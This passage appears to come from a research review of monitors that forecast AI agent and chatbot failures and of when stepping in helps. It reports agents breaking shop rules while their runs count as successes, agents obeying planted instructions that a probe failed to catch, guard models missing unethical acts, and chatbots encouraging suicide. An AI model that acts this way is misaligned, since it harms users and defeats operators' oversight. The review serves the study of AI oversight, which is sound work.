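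An operator can't tell from a probability what to look at, so PrefixGuard also builds a finite-state model, which works like a flow chart. Each state groups histories with similar risk, and each new event moves the run to another state. The program merges two histories if chance could explain the difference in their failure rates and if the same next event leads to similar risks from both. The resulting models had 5 to 32 states on average and kept about 91% of the recurrent network's ranking score.

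In one example, two agents try to restore picture messaging on a customer's phone. Both diagnose the fault and refill the data allowance. One then checks the network settings, switches the phone from 2G to a faster network and solves the problem, staying in a low-risk state. The other repeats repairs that leave the phone on 2G. It enters a state with a 97% risk at step 13, and the run fails at step 20. The chart shows where the two runs diverge, but someone still has to read the log to find out why.

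### Learning from the first uncorrected mistake

PrefixGuard learns only from final outcomes, so with an unlimited horizon it treats the correct early steps of a failed run as signs of failure. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* avoids this by using a language model to find the first critical error that the agent never corrects. Only steps from that error onward count as failing. In a check on 150 failed runs, the model placed the error within one step of the human label 80% of the time.

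The monitor uses 31 measurements of what the agent has done, such as repeated clicks and error messages. It can also prompt the agent ten times at the same point for its intention, its next action and the result it expects. Disagreement among the ten answers suggests confusion. In one run, an agent had to set a due date in January 2030 but clicked "Previous Month" at step 8 instead of choosing the year. It repeated the click at step 9, which raised the behavior-based risk score. At step 11, the agent named seven different things to click across its ten answers, and the disagreement-based score jumped to 0.96. The agent kept going until it reached its limit of 30 steps.

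The monitor caught 32% of failures on two web benchmarks while stopping at most 10% of successful runs by mistake. A catch counts only if it comes at or after the critical error, so the 32% measures quick detection of mistakes, with time left to save the rest of the run, rather than prediction of future ones.

The new labels also reduced the share of successful runs stopped by mistake from around 90% to 28%, at a threshold of 0.5. This comparison overstates the improvement because labeling fewer steps as failing lowers the scores for all runs. Fewer runs would then cross a fixed threshold even if the monitor were no better at telling successful runs from failing ones.

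### Stopping a run and starting again

Some systems end a run when it seems likely to fail. *AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) does this to save battery power on laptops that run agents locally. It uses the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, how much the model wrote, and how closely each step repeats the last. Its AUROC in the early steps was only 0.6 to 0.7, but it still cut the energy wasted on failed runs by 15–20% while losing under 5% of successes. Stopping more runs can increase the waste, because some of them would have succeeded and the energy already spent on them is lost.

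In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) read the model's internal activity after each of the first six rounds and could stop the run at any of them. Each check can mistakenly stop runs that would have succeeded, and these losses can add up. Two checks that each stop 2% of successful runs will together stop between 2% and 4%, depending on how much they overlap. The researchers therefore tried 46,656 combinations of limits and chose the one that saved the most text while keeping the overall loss within a target. With a target of losing 10% of successful runs, the system saved 25% to 60% of the text that small models generated in a crafting game and a shopping task, compared with 3% to 40% for the best single check.

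In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), Wang, Lyu and colleagues tested a monitor on agents that fix software bugs in up to 100 steps. The monitor is a small language model that reads the bug report and the last eight steps, and it raises no alarms during the first 20 steps. With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, it saved 15% to 20% of tokens across four agents. For the Qwen3.6-27B agent, it saved 20.4%, compared with 11.4% for a rule based only on the number of steps taken.

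Wang and colleagues also restarted the stopped runs, using false-alarm targets of 10% and 25% because a 5% target stops too few runs for restarts to help much. Their percentages for Qwen3.6-27B at the 25% target imply the following counts among 500 test runs, of which the monitor stopped 194.

| After the alarm | 114 runs that would have failed | 80 runs that would have succeeded | Net change in successes |
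|---|---|---|---|
| Start afresh | 23 succeed | 22 fail | +1 |
| Start afresh, with the old edits available | 33 succeed | 7 fail | +26 |

Starting the new run from scratch gained almost nothing. Letting it inspect the old edits, and use or ignore them, raised the success rate from 66.6% to 71.8% but used 44% more tokens than letting every run finish once. With the 10% target, the same method reached 69.8% and used 30% more tokens.

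### Hard tasks and bad runs

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) examines whether monitors recognise bad runs or only hard tasks. In one example, the same agent tried ten times to fix each of two bugs in Django, a tool for building websites. It fixed the first bug nine times and the second only once. A predictor that uses no information from the runs could assign every attempt at the first bug a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% risk.

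AUROC compares each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful ones, which makes 100 pairs. A tie counts as half.

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second bug | First bug | 81 | 81 |
| First bug | First bug | 9 | 4.5 |
| Second bug | Second bug | 9 | 4.5 |
| First bug | Second bug | 1 | 0 |

The total is 90 out of 100, so the AUROC is 0.90. But for either bug alone, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. The predictor can't tell which attempts at a given bug will fail, because its scores reflect only which bug is harder.

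Here, 18 of the 100 pairs compare attempts at the same task. In a dataset with 500 tasks and ten attempts at each, such pairs made up about 0.07% of the total. A monitor that improved from guessing to perfect ranking within every task would raise its overall AUROC there by only about 0.0003, so overall AUROC is almost useless for measuring whether a monitor can tell a bad run from a good one at the same task.

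Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore measured *within-task AUROC*, which compares only runs of the same task by the same model. The table shows their results for about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama 3 models.

| What the predictor sees | Overall AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Only how often the model fails the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
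| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The signs of a bad run grow stronger as the run goes on. The dropout of short runs doesn't fully explain this, since the signs also grew stronger up to turn 10 among runs that all lasted at least that long. But in 67,074 runs of a stronger coding agent, within-task AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than chance, even after 20 turns.

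Other monitors did no better early on. EarlyEval, a released system, scored 0.49 to 0.52 within a task after one step. The researchers also rebuilt Automata, a published monitor. Their version matched the original's overall score of about 0.80 on complete runs but scored only 0.507 within a task after one turn. Probes of two models' internal activity averaged 0.51.

Failures were also harder to predict in stronger agents. Across 17 models, within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The models differ in more than strength, but if the pattern holds, failures will become harder to foresee as agents improve.

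Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested how accurate a monitor would need to be by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counting the tasks solved. Choosing tasks the agent was likely to solve worked far better than stopping runs early. Adding a simulated monitor to task selection helped only when the monitor's within-task AUROC after five turns reached about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, or 0.93 with five million. The early monitors they tested scored 0.50 to 0.55.

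Those break-even figures apply to an operator who has hundreds of tasks and can drop one to try another. Someone who needs a particular bug fixed can't switch to an easier task. The figures also leave out any damage a failing agent might do. Including that damage could make stopping worthwhile even with a weaker monitor.

### Agents that change direction

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' own confidence predicted success much better at the end of a run than earlier. The agents worked on research questions that take many searches to answer. Five models stated their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step, and the researchers also calculated uncertainty from the probabilities of the generated words. At the end of a run, stated confidence predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure exceeded 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all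 were still below 0.70.

They propose *path switching* as the explanation, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for ambassadors, then Nobel laureates, then both together, while its confidence fell from 70% to 55%. At the next step, it opened a page about Francis L. Bartels, the right answer, and its confidence rose to 85%. A monitor that treated falling confidence as a warning would have raised an alarm just before the agent found him.

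Switches of this kind appeared in 87% of runs on the hardest-to-search benchmark, with an average of 8.5 per run. Before the last switch, confidence barely correlated with whether the answer would be right (below 0.15). Five steps after it, the correlation was 0.3 to 0.5. Path switching may explain only part of this rise, because steps after the last switch also come later in the run, when the agent has gathered more evidence.

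Coding agents switched less often, perhaps because their edits stay in the files and make it harder to change direction. Their stated confidence was more informative halfway through, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78. These figures compare runs across tasks, so some of the confidence may reflect how hard the task looked. That may explain why they seem to contradict the poor early results of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues. The 0.85 at the end of research runs may also partly reflect how hard the tasks looked.

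Li and colleagues recommend waiting for the agent to finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low. For a similar number of steps, this gave more correct answers than making the agent stop and reflect whenever its confidence dropped. Waiting makes sense when the worst outcome is a wrong answer that nobody has used yet, but it would be too late for an agent that might delete a database before it finishes.

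### What survives of the favourable results

The objection about hard tasks applies most strongly to PrefixGuard, because every task in its test data also appears in its training data. On τ²-Bench, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted a run's outcome with a median AUROC of 0.86 using only the outcomes of the same agent's other attempts at the task. Their collection and PrefixGuard's each contain 10,832 runs, so the two studies probably used the same ones.

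The timing of PrefixGuard's alarms also fits this explanation. With an unlimited horizon, when it caught a failing run on SkillsBench, an average of 80% of the run remained at the first alarm. A monitor could raise an alarm that early by recognising a task that agents usually fail. Performance with a three-step horizon is harder to explain this way because the score has to rise near the end of a failing run, although signs that any run is about to end could help the monitor. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured performance on unseen tasks or agents.

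The other favourable studies train and test on different tasks. The web monitor worked about as well on categories of website that were absent from its training data. But separating tasks doesn't remove the problem, because a predictor can still rely on how hard a new task looks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite one that reached an AUROC of 0.841 on new coding tasks without data from any run. Comparing attempts at the same task would show whether a monitor detects more than task difficulty, but the main results of these studies don't make that comparison. Pham and colleagues couldn't make it because they had only one run per task.

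Wang and colleagues come closest to showing what observing the run adds to the prediction. They removed the recent steps from their monitor's input, leaving the bug report and, presumably, the step count that its alarm rule uses.

| Agent | False-alarm target | Failures caught without the recent steps | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5% | 39.0% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25% | 62.9% | 69.1% |
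| Qwen3.6-27B | 5% | 22.8% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 25% | 56.3% | 68.3% |

Most of the failures could be predicted without reading what the agent had done, but reading it improved prediction by up to 12 percentage points. This is more consistent with the within-task results than it first appears, because the monitor issues no warnings during the first 20 steps, which gives signs of a bad run time to build up. Its training also included pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task.

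The restarts show that an agent's success depends heavily on the task. Starting again with no memory of the first attempt, the agent succeeded in 58 of the 80 stopped runs that would have succeeded without a restart (73%), compared with 23 of the 114 that would have failed (20%). Most of the correct alarms were therefore on tasks that the agent was likely to fail again.

A monitor that recognises hard tasks can still save money, and the runs in these studies did use fewer tokens. But an operator could get much of that benefit by estimating difficulty before the run starts and giving hard tasks to a stronger model or a person. An alarm based on difficulty also doesn't show which step went wrong.

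### From failed tasks to broken limits

An agent that oversteps its limits may show none of the usual signs of failure, such as loops and errors, because overstepping can be the quickest way to finish the task. In the check of five shop rules described earlier, slightly more than half of the runs that broke a rule had counted as successes.

Huang and colleagues found that agents were more likely to fail after one kind of careless behavior. They added a rule that an agent must look something up between any two changes it makes to a customer's records. Among runs in the same state of the flow chart, those that had followed the rule and were ready for another change had a 10% risk of failing within three steps, compared with 31% for those that had broken it. A violation can therefore warn of a failed task, but the analysis doesn't show whether anything predicts the violation itself.

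Some breaches can be blocked without being predicted. For example, a program can check an order's status when the agent tries to cancel it, and block the cancellation if it is forbidden. But such checks only work if they cover the whole policy. In five of the 21 successful runs that broke a shop rule, the shop's software never rejected the forbidden action.

Forecasts matter more when no simple rule describes the harm, but neither of the two attempts discussed earlier gave operators a reliable warning. The guard models in *PreAct-Bench* failed to flag most unethical acts before they happened, and the probe in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* caught no case of an agent obeying planted instructions when false alarms were limited to 5%.

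Gradual task drift is harder to forecast because it may have no clear starting point. Bogdanov and colleagues avoided this problem in their test of patience by giving agents one definite temptation, but they measured the average risk of giving in at each step, which doesn't show whether the agent in a particular run is about to do so.

A test of such forecasts could also have the problem illustrated by the two Django bugs. If attackers' instructions appeared only in shopping tasks, a monitor could score well by flagging every shopping task. A better test would run the same agent many times on the same task with the same planted instruction. The monitor would have to predict in which runs the agent will obey, before it obeys in any of them. If the agent obeyed 2% of the time, it would take 2,000 runs to collect about 40 breaches.

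## When can a bad trajectory still recover, and does stepping in help?

A risk score estimates what will happen if an interaction carries on as before. To decide whether to step in, an operator also needs to know what would happen after a clarifying question, a handover to a person or some other response. Accurate predictions don't guarantee that stepping in will help. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) reports that acting on accurate predictions of failure cut one agent's success rate from 64% to less than 39%.

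### The point of no return

Suppose two of the online shop's conversations each have a 60% risk of ending in a forbidden refund. The first customer doesn't know about the thirty-day rule. If the chatbot asks when her blender arrived and explains the rule, the risk falls to 5%. The second customer knows the rule and wants to get around it, so the same reply leaves the risk at 60%. The monitor correctly gives both conversations the same score, but the reply helps only in the first.

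A trajectory is *unrecoverable* if no available action keeps the chance of harm below a stated level. For a prefix h and a level λ, this means that

P(harm | h, a) ≥ λ for every available action a

If the level is 10% and the question is the only possible response, the second conversation is unrecoverable. If the shop can also hand the customer to a staff member, and this lowers the risk to 4%, the conversation becomes recoverable. The risk score covers only the risk of carrying on, so a conversation with a 90% risk may be recoverable while one with a 15% risk may not be.

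Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, use the strictest version of this idea, a *dead end*, which is a state from which a bad outcome is certain whatever doctors do next. For each treatment, their method estimates the patient's chance of death assuming the best treatment from then on. In records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, they estimated that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival. These estimates are uncertain because the records show only the treatments that doctors chose. A patient can live for some time after reaching a dead end, so a monitor could correctly predict a death hours ahead but still too late for anyone to prevent it.

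Stopping can be the wrong action. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that refuses to steer a car heading for an obstacle. The paper's guardrail therefore pairs a monitor with a fallback policy that can take over. To judge whether a state is safe, the guardrail compares how close each course of action would ever come to failure and picks the one that stays farthest from it. If even that course ends in failure, the state is unrecoverable. In simulated driving and shopping, the guardrail was more accurate than guards that classify text, and it did not reduce task performance.

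The point of no return can come well before a mistake becomes visible. *PIVOT* (2026) located it in 20 failed travel-planning runs by resuming them from different steps. It fell in the middle of the run in 14 cases, at the first step in four and at the last step in two. These locations are approximate, since a single attempt to resume a run gave a location within one step of the majority result only 63% of the time.

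Better tools for undoing actions can move this point. In a case from *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), returning to an earlier saved state fixed a run that written feedback alone could not. *AgentRewind* (2026) gives agents a rewind command that restores their context and the environment under the system's control. It could restore a deleted file in that environment but not take back an email that someone had already read.

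### The same risk, different responses

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how often the two-conversation problem occurs in ALFWorld, the text game of household tasks. They replayed runs up to a chosen step, then compared continuing, handing over to an expert program and quitting. Among partial runs with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Recalibrating the score can't separate these cases, because it changes the scores without changing their order.

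The researchers then trained the same type of program on the same features to predict the value of a handover instead of the chance of failure. This reduced the average loss from 0.51 to 0.09, measured against always choosing the best action.

A live test on 300 new tasks used GPT-5.4 as the expert. A monitor that reacted to the risk of failure handed 48% of the tasks to it, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. A monitor trained on the results of each action handed over 35%, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. Handing over every task gave a 40% success rate.

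The benefit was much smaller on two sets of reasoning problems, where the only help available was having the same model check its answer. Even in the live test, where a success counted as 1, quitting as 0 and a failure as −1, the better monitor scored just 0.03 more than quitting every task immediately.

### Mistakes that agents correct themselves

Sometimes the best response is to wait, because agents can correct their own errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using desktop programs and websites. The agents corrected 725 of them without help, including 55% of errors in the desktop collection and 33% in the web one. The median correction took two or three steps, but the slowest took 78. These rates may be too low because agents have little time to correct errors made near the end of a run (a form of censoring).

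Correcting only some errors did little good. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they corrected every error, 18% when they corrected some and 21% when they corrected none.

Duan and colleagues also built a program that predicts, when an error occurs, whether the agent will leave it uncorrected. The program caught 59% to 75% of the uncorrected errors, depending on the agent, and about 70% of its warnings were right. They didn't test any interventions, so it is unclear how many of those errors an outside prompt would have fixed.

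### Waiting for an argument to calm down

Arguments between people can also cool off without help, which is why Kim and colleagues' method sometimes holds back an alarm. They first had nine volunteers play a game that tested how well people forecast personal attacks on Reddit. Players saw one comment at a time and chose whether to raise an alarm or reveal the next comment. After a warm-up, each played two rounds of ten discussions, half of which ended in an attack.

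In the second round, the volunteers were right 70% of the time, about as often as the best model, Gemma 2. They raised false alarms in 15.6% of harmless discussions, compared with the model's 36.2%, but they caught only 55.6% of attacks. The 15.6% figure matches seven false alarms in 45 discussions, a sample small enough that the actual rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 30%.

The volunteers raised alarms at lower levels of tension than the model did. On average, the model's score was 0.61 at their alarms and 0.72 at its own. But the score fell immediately after only 24% of their alarms, compared with 61% of the model's, which suggests that they could often tell when an argument was about to calm down.

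*AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) found similar restraint in people who could step in while a student worked on brain teasers. People stepped in on 74% of questions, typically about three quarters of the way through. Language models stepped in on 94%, about a quarter of the way through. On the six questions the student would have solved alone, people interfered 37% of the time and models 72%.

Kim and colleagues' method imitates the volunteers. When Gemma 2's score for a discussion passes the alarm threshold, a language model writes ten possible next replies, and Gemma 2 rescores the discussion with each one added. If more than seven of the ten bring the score down to the threshold or below, the program waits for the next real comment. Otherwise, it raises the alarm.

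| Method | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 with its usual threshold | 70.9% | 34.3% | 76.1% |
| Waiting when most simulated replies are calm | 70.9% | 26.7% | 68.4% |
| Waiting at random | 69.4% | 30.2% | 69.0% |
| Gemma 2 with a stricter threshold | 70.0% | 26.7% | 66.8% |

The average warning shortened only slightly, from 3.9 comments to 3.8. In the last row, a stricter threshold could achieve the same false-alarm rate, with recall only 1.6 points lower than the new method's. Most of the improvement in false alarms therefore comes from accepting more misses. The simulations add some information, especially since the researchers chose the stricter threshold using the test data, which gives it an advantage. However, the simulations extend only one reply ahead, so they can't detect an argument that will take several comments to settle.

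### Who should accept more misses?

Accuracy stayed the same because half of the discussions in the data end in an attack. In 1,000 such discussions, the method avoids about 38 false alarms and misses about 38 more attacks. If only one discussion in 100 ended in an attack, the method would avoid about 750 false alarms in 10,000 discussions and miss about eight more attacks. Waiting would then be worthwhile if a missed attack were less than about 98 times as bad as a false alarm.

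Most forums would probably accept that tradeoff for insults, which a moderator can delete. Forum members experience both the false alarms and the insults, so they are well placed to choose the threshold. But the same tradeoff would be hard to accept for suicide or a weapon recipe.

With harm this grave, the operator saves money by reviewing fewer alarms, while someone else suffers from the misses. Outsiders have no say in the threshold, and users in a crisis can't weigh the risk. This conflict of interest is a good reason to let clinicians, regulators or others who can represent the victims set the limit on misses. Waiting can still be useful if it delays only the disruptive part of the response. For example, a stronger model could check the conversation immediately while the operator waits to contact anyone.

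### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model as a critic to predict whether an agent's run would fail. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on unseen tasks. When it estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. The system could intervene up to three times per run. The table shows the range of results for both interventions, with and without recalibrated probabilities.

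| Tasks | Agent | Success without the critic | Success with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that require several facts) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA (varied assistant tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
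| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

The critic helped only on ALFWorld, where agents nearly always failed, and it didn't help much there. To explain this, let p be the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. Then

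change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Intervention raises the overall success rate when p > d/(r + d), where p is the share of runs that would fail without it, r is the share of those runs it rescues, and d is the share of otherwise successful runs it causes to fail. In a pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen, p was about 89%, r was 12% and d was 56%. The threshold was therefore 0.56/0.68, or 82%, which is below p, so intervention should help. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best version raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points.

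The rule is less predictive than it looks, because it is met exactly when intervention rescues more runs than it ruins. A pilot could check that by comparing success rates with and without intervention. The formula is more useful than that comparison only if the failure rate later changes while r and d stay the same. The estimate of d is also uncertain, because only about one in nine pilot runs succeeded without intervention.

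On HotPotQA, the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, in runs where the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. A single interruption often made it abandon a correct answer. In a separate comparison, Qwen succeeded in 57% of runs with no intervention, 51% when the critic intervened, and 49% when interventions were equally frequent but randomly timed. Even with perfect prediction, intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would have raised success by just 4 to 8 percentage points, compared with 7 to 11 points from running each task twice and always picking the better result.

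More detailed advice wasn't reliably better than these crude interventions. When the warning explained the problem, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes cases in which the advice was correct but the agent couldn't follow it.

The benefit also depends on what an operator does after stopping a run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated a perfect monitor on a collection of coding runs. Stopping runs early when they were going to fail increased the number of tasks solved only with a budget of 25 million tokens, not with budgets of two to ten million.

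Stopping runs early can raise the success rate among finished runs while reducing the number of tasks solved. *Learn then Bet* (2026) describes a monitor that cut a coding agent's token use by 34% and raised the share of correct results among finished runs from 18.3% to 21.6%, but also stopped 13.6% of the runs that would have succeeded. These percentages match 22 correct results from 120 runs without the monitor and 19 from 88 finished runs with it.

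### Measuring what an intervention changes

We can't tell from ordinary logs whether stepping in helps, because staff tend to step in when a conversation already looks bad. Suppose the shop's staff ask a clarifying question in the 100 conversations that worry them most, and 30 of those end in a forbidden refund, compared with 50 of the other 1,000. The question would appear to make a forbidden refund six times as likely, even if it had cut the number in those 100 conversations from 60 to 30.

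Randomly assigning flagged conversations to one of two forms of help, as suggested earlier, avoids this problem because the two groups then differ only by chance. The shop would need about 390 conversations per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between risks of 60% and 50%. For a rarer harm, with risks of 2% and 1%, it would need about 2,300 per group.

With agents, researchers can often try several responses from the same point, as Zhang and colleagues did. They kept a replay only if it matched the original run step by step. A single attempt at each action can still mislead, because an agent may succeed or fail by luck. When they repeated the attempts five times, the best action changed at 4% of tested points in ALFWorld and 8% in a science game. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* recommends repeated pairs of runs, with and without the intervention,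 for the same reason.

Chats are harder to replay in this way because, as mentioned earlier, a program would have to play the user.

### Choosing a response

Stepping in is worthwhile if the reduction in risk, multiplied by the penalty for the harm, exceeds the penalty for the response. With the earlier penalties of 10 for a missed harm and 0.1 for a clarifying question, asking the question reduces the expected loss by 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 in the first of the two conversations with 60% risk. In the second, it doesn't reduce the risk, so it isn't worth even the 0.1 penalty. The table compares the main options.

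| Response | Can the operator reverse it? | Cost to a wrongly flagged user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer automatic check | Yes | Little or no delay | Prevents nothing unless another response follows |
| Clarifying question | Yes | One extra message | An attacker can lie |
| Switch to another model | Yes, at the next turn | Possibly slower or more cautious answers | The new model may make the same mistake |
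| Pause before an irreversible action | Yes, by approving the action | A delay | The system must recognise such actions |
| Human review | Only partly, since the reviewer has read the chat | A delay and a loss of privacy | Reviewers have limited time |
| Ending the session | Only partly, even if the user can return | Lost work or lost help | The user may continue elsewhere or be left alone in a crisis |

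For agents, the decision to step in can depend on what the next action would do. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by how far a system can undo them, from those that don't change the outside world to irreversible ones. *AgentTether* (2026) applies a similar idea while an agent is working. Its monitor checks whether each action fits the task, and is most sensitive to destructive actions and least to information gathering. A language model confirms high-risk cases, and the system then chooses the least disruptive response.

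Pausing before every irreversible action doesn't require a forecast. But the system may not know whether an earlier action took effect. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) notes that a log can record a call to an outside service without showing what the call did. If a payment request times out, for instance, an agent that restarts from a saved state might pay twice.

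### What developers do

Several of these responses are already in use. Anthropic and Google run closer checks on suspicious exchanges, as described earlier. OpenAI has changed how its model replies to people in distress. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update led to 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards. This figure doesn't measure what happened to users afterwards.

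An outside test also found progress. Fried and Mills (2026), in *AI safety gaps*, report on more than 50,000 conversations that the nonprofit Transluce simulated between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Leading models were less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions, but most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing farewell notes, even when the user was clearly distressed.

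In 2026, OpenAI also introduced a feature that lets users name a trusted person whom ChatGPT can contact if the user seems to be at risk of suicide. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that someone in crisis may struggle to set it up.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens and said it would notify parents about dangerous chats. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October, found that these alerts often failed. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. If those accounts were typical, fewer than about one in five accounts would produce an alert in the same situation.

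Human review can also come too late. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. An alarm raised three turns before the harm doesn't help the user if nobody reads it until the next day.
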